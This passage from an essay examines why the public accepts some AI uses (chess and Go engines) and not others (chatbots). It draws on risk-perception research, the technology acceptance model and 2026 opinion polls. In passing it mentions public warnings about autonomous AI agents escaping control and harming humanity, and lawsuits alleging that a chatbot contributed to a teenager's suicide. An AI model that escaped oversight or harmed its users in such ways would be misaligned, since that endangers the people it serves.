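Millions of people may be using the same chatbot, and a fault in it could affect any of them. A single death after conversations with it can therefore make every other conversation seem more dangerous. Nobody appears to have tested this for chatbots, but it would explain why a few cases could affect opinion more than their number suggests.

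### Criticisms of the rating studies

Like the German and American equations for AI, these results describe average ratings and may not hold for individuals. Slovic and colleagues checked this with 95 people. Across hazards, perceived risk correlated at 0.81 with the wish to see the risk reduced. When they compared people's ratings of one hazard at a time, the average correlation was 0.43. The correlation between dread and perceived risk was weaker, reaching 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. They rightly note that careless answers and different ways of using a scale weaken correlations between individuals, and that no correlation can appear where everyone agrees, but they still claim only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals. Dread is more useful for explaining why the public fears one technology more than another than for explaining why some people fear chatbots and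 others do not.

Results can also depend on which hazards a study includes. *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues* applied the 1978 approach to 15 health topics with 159 people, and found that greater perceived risk went with more perceived benefit for some topics and less for others. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no link between perceived risk and benefit across their 30 items. By contrast, Germans asked about possible AI developments usually thought the riskier ones were less useful. The older findings may therefore not fully apply to AI.

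Another problem is that the researchers chose the scales. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people directly how similar pairs of hazards were, the answers often differed from what the scales implied. People thought homicide was like war and terrorism, although its ratings were very different. Slovic and colleagues answer that direct comparisons can pick up similarities unrelated to risk, and they accept that there is no single correct map.

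Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that studies of individual risk perception ignore the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. Slovic and colleagues replied that it is still useful to know how individuals think about risk, even if this cannot settle every question. They largely conceded the point, and recent polling on AI suggests that Douglas and Wildavsky were at least partly right. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats think the risks of AI are very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Both groups live with the same technology, so its features alone cannot explain the 24-point gap.

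Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued in 1982 that disputes about risk are really about whether people accept the institutions making the decisions and how society shares out the hazards and benefits. Slovic and colleagues replied that research on how people perceive risk can challenge social and political assumptions as well as reinforce them. Distrust is common in the case of AI, with 74% of Americans telling Quinnipiac University in September 2026 that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

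Researchers also disagree about how much policy should reflect the public's view of risk. *Risk within Reason* argues that society overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers, and to those of new technologies, while neglecting voluntary ones such as driving and diet. Starr, in a letter to a newspaper columnist, rejected policies "drawn from the viscera rather than from the brain". Slovic and colleagues think the public's idea of risk is broader than a count of deaths and that policy should take this broader idea into account. The public's judgements help to explain what it accepts, whoever is right about policy.

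### The harms people name in 2026

Polls on AI cover several harms that the 1978 scales did not, such as losing a job or being deceived. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 American adults from a probability sample. In April, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold conversations with 1,263 British adults. It asked them to imagine speaking directly to the leaders of the biggest AI companies and then asked, "What would you want to say to them about AI?", without giving them a list of harms to choose from.

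| Source (2026) | What people judged or discussed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Whether people using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents harming humanity, worries them more | 52% people using AI, 33% autonomous agents |
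| AP-NORC, September | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, September | Importance of the government protecting US workers | About 80% extremely or very important |
| YouGov, April (UK) | What they would say to the leaders of AI companies | 32% raised misuse, 31% jobs, 26% catastrophe, 18% privacy |

Quinnipiac's poll followed public warnings about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaping control, which may have made survival seem more pressing than usual. Even then, more people worried about what other people would do with AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Americans were also concerned about jobs but optimistic about scientific advances.

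Far more people express a fear when a pollster suggests it than raise it themselves. Almost three-quarters of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, but only about a quarter of YouGov's British group brought up catastrophe, a category that also included weapons and military use. Part of the gap may be due to differences in country or sample. YouGov warns that its group does not represent the British population, since it consists of people who agreed to be interviewed by an AI. It probably includes few people who refuse to use chatbots.

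Job loss came up almost as often as misuse, and people cannot protect themselves from it by refusing to use AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. However, the AP-NORC question measures what people want from the government, and someone can think protecting workers is important without expecting to lose their own job.

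Two of YouGov's categories included deception. The misuse category covered scams and deepfakes, which are generated images, videos or voices that imitate real people. One man feared that someone could fake a child's voice to alarm a parent. YouGov also put harm to young people under misuse, so the results do not show how many people had children in mind. The reliability of information, which covered errors and bias as well as deepfakes, was the second most common category, after productivity.

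Many people also want AI to be developed more cautiously. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought too slowly. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted American AI companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development.

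All these questions are about AI in general or its most powerful future versions. They do not measure how much harm people expect from asking a chatbot for a recipe, and none is about game-playing programs.

### Harm to children and to people who do not use AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company after his suicide, alleging that his conversations with its chatbots had contributed to his death. Other families have brought similar cases. A lawsuit's allegations are unproven when it is filed, and a suicide seldom has a single cause. Still, the alleged harm has three features that make a danger more objectionable: it was fatal, the person who died was a child, and a parent may not know what a chatbot is telling their child.

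The boy chose to use the service, so his exposure was voluntary in Starr's narrow sense. But most people would not hold a 14-year-old responsible for that choice the way they would hold an adult responsible for choosing to ski. Like Starr's comparison, the rating scale measures whether people take on a risk voluntarily but not whether they are old enough to judge it.

The data centres that run AI systems affect people who did not choose to use AI. A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity and often water, and residents in many parts of the United States have opposed plans to build one nearby. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were prominent in major political races before the November 2026 elections. Someone living next to a data centre may bear the noise and disruption without ever using a chatbot, while most of the users live elsewhere. Slovic's dread dimension includes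 this uneven distribution of risks and benefits.

However, people can oppose a data centre without opposing AI. They may object to any large industrial building next door, and data centres also run services unrelated to chatbots. In YouGov's conversations, only 15% of people mentioned AI's effects on the environment, about half the share who mentioned jobs.

### A chess engine and a chatbot compared

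The table compares a chess engine with a general chatbot on six features drawn from this research and the cases above. "Data" marks a survey result or a documented case, and "inference" marks a judgement based on how the systems work. No entry comes from a study in which people rated both systems.

| Feature | Chess engine | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Do people choose to be exposed? | Usually, because a player has to start the program (inference) | Partly. About half of American adults do not use chatbots (data), but they may receive text written by one without knowing it (inference) |
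| Who controls it? | Mostly the player, who can close it at little cost (inference) | The user controls the conversation and a company controls the system (inference). Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies (data) |
| How far can harm spread? | Usually no further than a game or a tournament (inference) | To many users at once if a widely used system has a fault (inference). 73% of Americans worry that future AI could threaten human survival (data, but not about chatbots specifically) |
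| Does it reach children? | Yes, but it gives them moves and evaluations, not personal advice (inference) | Yes. Families have sued over the deaths of minors (data on the lawsuits, not on the cause of death) |
| Does it affect non-users? | Mainly the opponents of people who cheat with it (inference) | Yes, through scams, lost jobs and data centres (data on public concern, inference on the size of the harm) |
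| Do people understand the danger? | Mostly, because the program does one thing (inference) | Less well, because it can do so many things (inference) |

The chatbot looks worse than the chess engine on every feature, though both reach children and both can affect people who do not use them. Much of the difference comes from the chatbot's wider range of uses. A bad move from a chess engine can lose someone a game, but the same chatbot can help one person write a condolence letter and another write a fraudulent email. People therefore have reason to worry about a chatbot even when their own use of it is harmless. A chess engine also runs on an ordinary phone or laptop, so few people will ever have to live next to a data center built to run one.

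This comparison probably explains opposition to chatbots as products better than opposition to particular uses. In the American study, emails and other office tasks were among the most acceptable uses of AI, although people typically use a general chatbot for such work. The company that runs the chatbot, its data centre and the possibility of misuse are the same whatever the user asks for, so if worries about these alone determined what people accept, they would also reject using AI for email.

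Choice does not explain the differences between uses very well either. In Pew's 2025 survey, far more Americans wanted AI to have a role in identifying criminal suspects than in matchmaking or religious advice. Starr's ratio would suggest the opposite, since people would presumably be free to ignore a matchmaking program or a religious chatbot, while suspects do not choose to be investigated.

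## Perceived usefulness and who receives the benefit

Perceived usefulness predicts well whether people will use a system themselves, and it is the obvious explanation for why they accept drafting emails with a chatbot. It predicts less reliably whether they approve of a use, partly because people who dislike a technology also tend to see less benefit in it, and partly because the benefit often goes to someone else.

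### The technology acceptance model

In the 1980s, many managers and professionals resisted the computer systems their organisations had bought for them. Fred Davis, an American information systems researcher, proposed that two beliefs largely determine whether someone uses a program. Perceived usefulness is how much a person believes the program would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how little effort they believe it would take to use. In Davis's technology acceptance model, these beliefs lead to an intention to use the program, and the intention leads to use. Ease of use may also work indirectly, by making a program seem more useful.

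Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested people's beliefs about how useful and how easy to use a program was, with six questions for each belief and 152 users of four programs. In the first study, usefulness correlated 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and ease of use correlated 0.45. In the second study, the correlations with people's predictions of their future use were 0.85 for usefulness and 0.59 for ease of use.

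These figures all come from self-reports. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw followed 107 users for 14 weeks in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989). Users' intentions after a one-hour introduction to the system correlated only 0.35 with their use of it 14 weeks later. By then, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in intentions, and the small effect of ease of use had faded. Other people's expectations had no effect.

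*LLMs for health* (2026) reports that perceived benefit predicted whether people intended to use a chatbot for health questions more strongly than perceived risk did. Benefit had a weight of 0.51, and risk had a weight of −0.16.

In Davis's model, however, "acceptance" means adoption. The questions leave out enjoyment. They also leave out people affected by someone else's use of the program, because they are only about the respondent's own work. For example, a person can find AI useful every day and still object when a parole board uses it.

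Many Americans seem to use AI themselves but oppose giving it a part in decisions about people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults from an opt-in sample. It found that 72% had used a major AI tool and 27% used one every day, yet between 45% and 54% thought AI should play no part in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Using AI is not always a choice, since 31% of employed adults said their job required it. People may also distrust AI even when they use it for their own purposes. Morga's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 70% did not trust financial advice from AI.

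### Why risk and benefit are hard to separate

In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who judged a technology to be riskier also tended to judge it less beneficial, and that both judgements followed their overall opinion of it. Yet a technology's risks and benefits are usually different things. The benefit of roller blades, for example, is fun, and one risk is colliding with a car. If anything, riskier technologies should be more beneficial, because people tend to ban or abandon dangerous things that have no benefit.

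One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge the risks and benefits of something by their general feeling about it instead of working out each separately. Another is that people asked about benefit subtract the risk first and report what is left. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested whether feeling plays a part.

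In the first study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half of them had 5.2 seconds for each rating. If people use their feelings as a shortcut, hurrying them should strengthen the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, and it did. The correlation across students averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 and 0.07. But the study was small, and the difference was only borderline significant when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items.

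In the second experiment, 213 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. The researchers randomly gave each student texts with one of four messages: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record and mentioned no benefits. Among students who read it, average perceived risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and average perceived benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

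Many students did not react this way. Only half of the attempts changed the targeted rating as intended. When they did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the same direction in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much each message changed the rating it did not mention.

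| Message of the text | Rating not mentioned | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The last result does not fit the theory that feeling worse about a technology makes people think it riskier, because people who read that a technology had little benefit did not rate it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that a lack of benefit may not provoke much feeling, or that people know useless things are seldom dangerous. They also point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. People might instead be inferring one from the other.

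These results add to the doubt about whether perceived benefit leads people to accept uses of AI, since people may rate a use as beneficial partly because they already like it. The experiments show that information about risk can change perceived benefit, but they did not measure whether it also changed how acceptable people found the technology.

Neither experiment covered AI. If their results carry over, news of a death linked to a chatbot could make chatbots seem less useful as well as more dangerous. Someone who sees no point in a chess engine would not also come to think it dangerous, based on the result for low benefit.

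### Tasks that people trust algorithms with

Perceived usefulness depends on the task as well as the technology. In 2019, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann reported that people rely less on algorithms for subjective tasks, which seem to call for opinion or intuition, than for objective ones, which involve measurable facts. They ran four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, another 2019 article, they explain that people often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

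How objective a task seems can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a test of two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the one claiming that studies show quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. Clicking shows curiosity but not necessarily approval.

People do not always distrust algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement in various estimation and forecasting tasks. Later results on subjective tasks are mixed. In one preregistered experiment, people who evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions did not systematically favour those from humans.

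People's behavior can also differ from their stated preferences. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that millions of Americans use dating websites that rely on algorithms to find potential partners. Yet most Americans told Pew they wanted AI to have no role in matchmaking. Users of dating sites may not think of the matching software as AI, or they may welcome suggestions as long as they make the decision themselves.

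The gap between objective and subjective tasks was still visible in July 2026, when YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 Americans to compare AI with humans. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse.

The stakes of a task seem to matter as well as its objectivity. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports that Americans are comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it doing their taxes. Calculating tax is about as objective as a task can be, but a mistake can be expensive.

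The 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey asked whether AI does particular tasks better than people, worse or about as well. According to Gallup, Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task covered in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys. This seems to mean that more people answered "worse" than "better", not that most people answered "worse". In 2023, for instance, 60% thought AI was at least as good as people at helping students with coursework, but far fewer thought it was better (Bentley-Gallup, 2023).

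Opinion has improved most on tasks where it was poor. In 2023, 68% of respondents to Tech.co's *Survey* thought AI was worse than people at driving, and 62% thought it was worse at giving medical advice. By 2026, these shares had fallen by seven and five points, and the share for financial advice had fallen by six. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people, not better. Opinion on hiring recommendations barely changed. Helping with homework was the only task where the share who thought AI was better than people rose, from 26% to 29%.

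Over the same three years, from 2023 to 2026, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good stayed at about 40%. People can therefore come to think AI is more competent without thinking it is better for society.

### Cheap legal advice and the lack of a human judge

In a German survey, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to weigh the benefits of legal AI against its risks. Respondents read a story in which a tenant and a landlord both ask a generative AI tool about their rights, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool decides the case without a human judge. They described the risks and benefits in their own words, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

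Respondents' average rating was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute, both slightly above the midpoint. The ratings were nearly equal even though European Union law treats only the second use as high-risk. This may be because respondents rated both uses after reading the same story, and because a tenancy dispute has lower stakes than a case that could lead to prison.

People thought AI legal advice would mainly help with procedure, such as drafting documents, and save time and money. For settling disputes, the main benefit they saw was saving time. Few expected better or more neutral decisions in either case. The most common worry in both cases was that AI would make mistakes. The lack of a human element was the second most common worry about settling disputes and the third about advice. People were mostly weighing speed and low cost against accuracy and human judgement,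 and some would accept AI only if lawyers supervised it.

The answers also show how a tool that helps each user can create problems for everyone. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer gains from a tool that drafts a complaint in minutes, but a few respondents feared that such tools would lead to more lawsuits. Others hoped that AI would reduce the workload of legal professionals, and both groups could be right about different cases.

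People who thought AI recommendations were fair, unbiased and trustworthy were more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks. How often they used generative AI made no significant difference, which is further evidence that adoption and approval are separate. But calling AI trustworthy is already close to approving of it, and the predictors together explained only 11% of the variance.

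### Benefits to users, companies and society

People do not always distinguish between a benefit to themselves and a benefit to society. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021. Respondents rated whether AI would benefit them personally and whether it would benefit society, both in general and in six specific uses, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and self-driving cars. The two ratings did not differ significantly for any of the six uses. For AI in general, 45% expected to benefit personally, and the same share expected society to benefit.

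O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people who saw more benefit in AI were much more likely to support using it, but perceived benefit had far less to do with whether they wanted careful management or government regulation. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that perceived benefit leads to support, though, and they acknowledge that a model with different causal assumptions could fit the data equally well.

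The survey had no questions about benefits to companies, so it cannot show whether people object when a company gains most. The table lists who could benefit from AI in four fields and what Americans think of each use. The beneficiaries are inferred from how the uses work. The figures on medicines and fraud come from Pew's 2025 survey, and the rest from Rutgers.

| Use | Who could benefit | Public opinion |
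|---|---|---|
| Developing medicines | Patients, drug companies and society | 66% want AI to have a role |
| Detecting fraud in benefits claims | Government and taxpayers | 70% want AI to have a role |
| Hiring | Mainly employers, though applicants could gain from fairer decisions | 34% would let AI assist but not decide, and fewer than 10% would let it decide unsupervised |
| Customer service | Companies that save on staff, and customers who get faster answers | 76% want companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers |

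Using AI to detect fraud is popular, although few people would notice any direct gain from it. A benefit to society can apparently be enough for people to accept a use of AI, even one that puts some individuals at risk of a false accusation. Most respondents probably imagine themselves as taxpayers rather than as wrongly accused claimants.

People can support a use of AI that makes money for a company. Drug companies would profit from medicines developed with AI, but patients would benefit too. In hiring, the employer saves time, but any mistake harms the rejected applicant. People may therefore care less about whether a company benefits than about whether those who bear the risk also benefit. The evidence is only suggestive, because hiring also raises questions of accountability, and because Pew asked whether AI should have a role at all while Rutgers asked how much authority it should have.

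Support for AI in medicine varies by use. Between 45% and 54% of Americans reject any use of AI in each of the five decisions Rutgers asked about, including who gets priority for a medical procedure. A new drug can help many patients at once, but moving one patient up a waiting list moves another down.

The evidence is weakest for customer service. The demand for disclosure covers decisions about customers, such as whether to grant a refund, but not ordinary questions about opening hours. It also does not show whether people think customers or companies gain more from a help-line chatbot.

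Americans have reasons to suspect that companies will keep the gains from AI. Only 27% told Gallup in 2026 that they had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* found that 80% of Americans think businesses have raised prices more than they needed to in order to increase profits. People who believe this are unlikely to expect lower prices when a company replaces its illustrators or call-centre staff with AI. This may be part of why AI-made advertisements are unpopular, since the advertiser saves money and the viewer gets no obvious benefit.

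The benefits of a chess engine are easier to trace than those of a chatbot. The player who runs the engine learns from its analysis, and no employer has to gain or lose anything. A chatbot can save an office worker an hour and help the employer manage with fewer staff. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, so even people who find a chatbot useful at work may expect to be worse off if it succeeds.

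## Entertainment value in chess engines, Go programs and computer opponents

Someone who plays chess against a phone on the train is playing for fun, a reason that Davis's questions about usefulness leave out. Later research found that enjoyment strongly affects whether people use software meant for pleasure. It is less clear that enjoyment makes a use acceptable to people who get none of it. Many people were alarmed when programs first beat the best human players.

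### Enjoyment and the use of software

In 2004 the information systems researcher Hans van der Heijden tested Davis's model on a Dutch website for film lovers. He used one survey to measure how useful, easy to use and enjoyable people found the site, and whether they intended to use it. Enjoyment and ease of use both predicted intentions better than usefulness did. Someone looking for fun has little reason to tolerate the awkwardness that an accountant will accept in a program that does the job.

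Van der Heijden called this kind of software hedonic, and software that helps people get something done utilitarian. Van der Heijden studied only one website, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. *Effects of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivators* (Wu and Lu, 2013) provides a broader test. Wu and Lu collected correlations from earlier research, including almost 200 between usefulness and the intention to use a system and 65 between enjoyment and intention. They sorted the systems by whether people used them mainly for work or study, mainly for pleasure, or for both. The table shows the average correlations.

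| Kind of system | Usefulness and intention | Enjoyment and intention | Usefulness and actual use | Enjoyment and actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work or study | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Pleasure | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Enjoyment clearly matters more for pleasure systems than for work systems. The evidence that it matters more than usefulness within pleasure systems is weaker. The difference between 0.61 and 0.56 for intentions could easily be due to chance. The gap is wider for actual use, but it was borderline significant, and only eight of the correlations with enjoyment came from pleasure systems.

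The pleasure category also mixes different kinds of systems, including online shopping, news, gambling and a system for trading shares. People who shop online presumably want the goods as well as enjoyment, so usefulness should matter to them. Games would be a purer test, but in the one study of an online gaming system that measured actual use, usefulness and enjoyment had almost the same correlation with use, at 0.52 and 0.50.

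*The Effects of Intrinsic, Extrinsic, Hedonic, and Utilitarian Motivations on IS Usage* (Nkwe and Cohen, 2017) combined 73 newer studies and again found that enjoyment had a stronger effect on people's intention to use a system when the system was meant for pleasure. Of all the motives examined, curiosity had the strongest link with that intention, so some people may try a program without expecting it to be useful or much fun.

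All of this research is about the people who use a system, so it can help explain why someone plays against a chess program, but not why other people don't mind. For enjoyment to explain acceptability, other people would have to consider a player's fun a good reason to allow the program, and none of these studies measured whether they do.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

People did not welcome Deep Blue, a chess computer built by the American company IBM, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. Their reaction suggests that playing a game was not enough to make a program welcome from the start.

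Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue the year before and expected to win again. He refused to discuss losing and told reporters, "I never lost in my life". He thought the computer played "like a god for one moment" in the second game. The Ringer (2018) describes him as spiritually as well as intellectually defeated by the end.

The American columnist Charles Krauthammer saw the same game as a warning of terrors to come. In a passage quoted in Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018), the computer's style of play disturbed him more than the result. Grandmasters had told him they would have taken the computer for a great human player. It seemed to have won with subtlety, when people expected a machine to win through calculation.

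Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue. According to the magazine Distillations, the IBM engineer Murray Campbell revealed long afterwards that one puzzling sacrifice came from a safeguard, which the developers had added so that Deep Blue would still make a move when it could not work out the best one. Kasparov had mistaken the result for human intelligence.

IBM also gave people reasons to think that the match was about more than chess. Spending a fortune on a machine that plays a board game can look frivolous, and the company talked about using the same technology to develop medicines, study DNA and manage nuclear arsenals. The mention of nuclear arsenals gave people a reason to find the machine frightening. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, notes that Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go program AlphaGo, later made similar promises about proteins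 and drugs.

### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

Go is an ancient board game, popular in China, Japan and Korea, in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has far more possible positions than chess, and for decades programs could not compete with professionals. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five games of a private match.

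Many Go players were impressed but not convinced. Fan was not among the world's best, and Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts still thought Lee Sedol might win when he faced the program in March. Lee, a South Korean with 18 international titles, expected to win 5–0 but lost 4–1.

Much of the reaction in South Korea was gloomy. Gizmodo's *AlphaGo’s Domination Has South Korea Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* quotes a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Korean Go reporter who recalled that many people drank after the first defeat. The Korea Herald's editorial *Reality check* described fears that AI would soon replace people in many intellectual jobs. The 22 people interviewed about the match for the study *Us vs. Them* (2017) spoke of AlphaGo as an "other" comparable to a human and feared that it might one day threaten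 human existence.

These sources are good evidence that some people were frightened, but they cannot show how many. Newspapers prefer striking headlines, and 22 people are too few to represent a country. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) mentions a British survey from the same week in which 60% feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% feared that it would destroy humanity. That survey was about AI in general and took place in another country, so it does not measure the effect of the match.

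Reactions also differed between countries. Curran, Sun and Hong compared 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles on the match and found that the Chinese ones more often portrayed AlphaGo as non-threatening. Brauner and colleagues, who report this comparison, take it as a sign of cultural differences in attitudes to AI. But 57 articles are a small sample, and readers may not have seen the program as journalists presented it.

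How companies presented their programs may also have mattered. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, argues that IBM and broadcasters presented the Deep Blue match as a struggle between humanity and an obscure machine, while DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as something people could cooperate with. Minocher thinks this contrast is too simple, because much of the coverage in 2016 was still about man against machine. The alarm in South Korea suggests that a friendlier presentation was not enough to reassure people there.

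However, Gizmodo also cites a Korean report that interest in Go had risen sharply, with many adults and children signing up for lessons. People frightened of a machine that played Go would be unlikely to rush to take up the game, so the fear seems to have been about what else such a machine could do.

### From opponents to training tools

Before AlphaGo, experienced players advised beginners to avoid computers in case they picked up bad habits. To see how opinion changed, Minocher studied newsletters of the American Go Association and 837 posts about AlphaGo from an online forum, written between 2016 and 2020.

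The journal *Nature*, which published the research behind AlphaGo, had called the program an oracle that people would have to take on faith. Players on the forum were more practical. When one asked what AlphaGo could do for the game, the most popular reply suggested analysing the endgame, creating practice problems and helping amateurs find their own mistakes. Others pointed out that a program better than any human would still not have solved Go, and would just be the best player available, as top professionals already were.

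The American Go Association also asked chess grandmasters, who had lived for years with computers stronger than they were, what to expect. They told Go players not to be afraid, but warned that things would change. One recalled that seven or eight fellow players used to help him prepare for games, but he no longer needed them because a computer could answer his questions.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo in May 2017, after it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Ke had boasted that AlphaGo might beat Lee Sedol but could not beat him, according to The China Project's *Go master defeated by Google software, mocked by silver spoon boy*. Most players had never had access to AlphaGo, and some helped build Leela Zero, an open alternative that anyone could run. The leading chess engine, Stockfish, is also free. Players who own their tools have less reason to worry about what a company will do with those tools,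 a common worry about chatbots.

The forum is mostly in English and attracts enthusiasts, so it does not represent all Go players or the wider public. Still, it shows that people who were strongly attached to the game, and had the most to lose from a machine that played better, soon looked for ways to use one.

Engines also changed how people watch chess. Broadcasts now usually show an engine's assessment as a bar beside the board, so a beginner can see at once when a grandmaster makes a mistake. Far more people watch than in Kasparov's day. The *New York Times* reported in 2020 that people had watched about 41 million hours of chess on the streaming service Twitch between March and August, four times as many as in the previous six months. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, although that figure counts registered accounts, many of which must be inactive.

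Engines probably did not cause this growth. Most of it came more than 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, when people were at home during the pandemic and Netflix had a hit with *The Queen's Gambit*, a series about a chess prodigy. But the figures disprove the fear that people would stop caring about human chess once machines played it better.

### Four explanations for the lack of opposition

The alarm of 1997 and 2016 did not turn into a movement against game-playing programs. There are at least four possible reasons: the programs are fun, losing to them does little harm, human players kept their audience and income, and the rules of a game limit what the programs can do. All four are true of most everyday uses of a chess program, so the history alone is not enough to tell which matters most, but particular cases help to separate them.

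Fun is the weakest of the four for chess engines. Even world champions have had no realistic chance against the best engines since the 2000s, and losing every game soon stops being entertaining. People mostly use full-strength engines to find their mistakes, which is useful but sometimes discouraging. If they accept engines for this purpose, fun cannot be necessary for acceptance.

Fun matters more for computer opponents, which developers deliberately make beatable. Chess apps offer weakened opponents at many levels, and some racing games speed up the computer's cars when they fall behind to keep the race close. Players sometimes complain that this makes their own skill count for less, but they are criticizing the game rather than the use of a machine as an opponent.

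Low stakes explain why amateurs accept these programs better than they explain why professionals do. An amateur who loses to a program can start another game. Lee Sedol received $170,000 for his match against AlphaGo, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, but losing still mattered to him. When he retired in November 2019, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game.

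The World Bank's *How is Korea preparing for the jobs of the future* mentions only that Lee announced his retirement after the defeat, which makes the link sound more direct than it was. He played professionally for more than three years after the match and was also in a dispute over money with the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is the Korean name for Go). His own explanation still deserves weight. A program can take the pleasure out of a game for someone whose pleasure came from being the best. Lee did not seem to think Go programs were morally wrong, since he chose to play one in his farewell match.

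Human chess players have kept their audience and income, which sets chess apart from work in which the customer only wants the result. People watch chess to see a person under pressure find a good move or miss one, and a stronger machine does not replace that. Engines play at a very high standard in their own tournaments, but human events attract far more attention. In Go, Lee Sedol even became more famous by losing to a machine. *Fame in defeat for S. Korean Go grandmaster* (2016) reports that few people outside Northeast Asia and the world of Go had known his name before the match.

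Top chess players can still earn good money. The 2025 Esports World Cup in Saudi Arabia included chess, with a prize fund of $1.5 million. People lower down may have done less well. A computer had taken over work for which the grandmaster once needed seven or eight helpers, and there was no campaign to save it. The loss affected few people, and much of the help may have been informal or unpaid, so it does not show that people would accept larger losses as calmly. In video games, artists and writers object strongly to AI-generated art and dialogue that could replace their work.

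**The limits set by the rules** are the explanation that best fits what people feared. A Go program can only choose where to place a stone. In 2016 Koreans worried about intellectual jobs and human existence, neither of which depended on a game of Go. When AI later started to write essays and answer medical questions, people directed their objections at the systems that did those things. However, players also had years to get used to strong programs, so familiarity could have produced the same result.

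Whether a contest seems fair also depends on its rules. When DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professional players of the video game StarCraft II in early 2019, critics complained that it could see more of the map at once than a person could and give commands with inhuman speed and precision. DeepMind restricted both in a later version. The critics wanted the machine to play under conditions closer to their own, but did not object to it playing StarCraft.

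### Cheating with an engine

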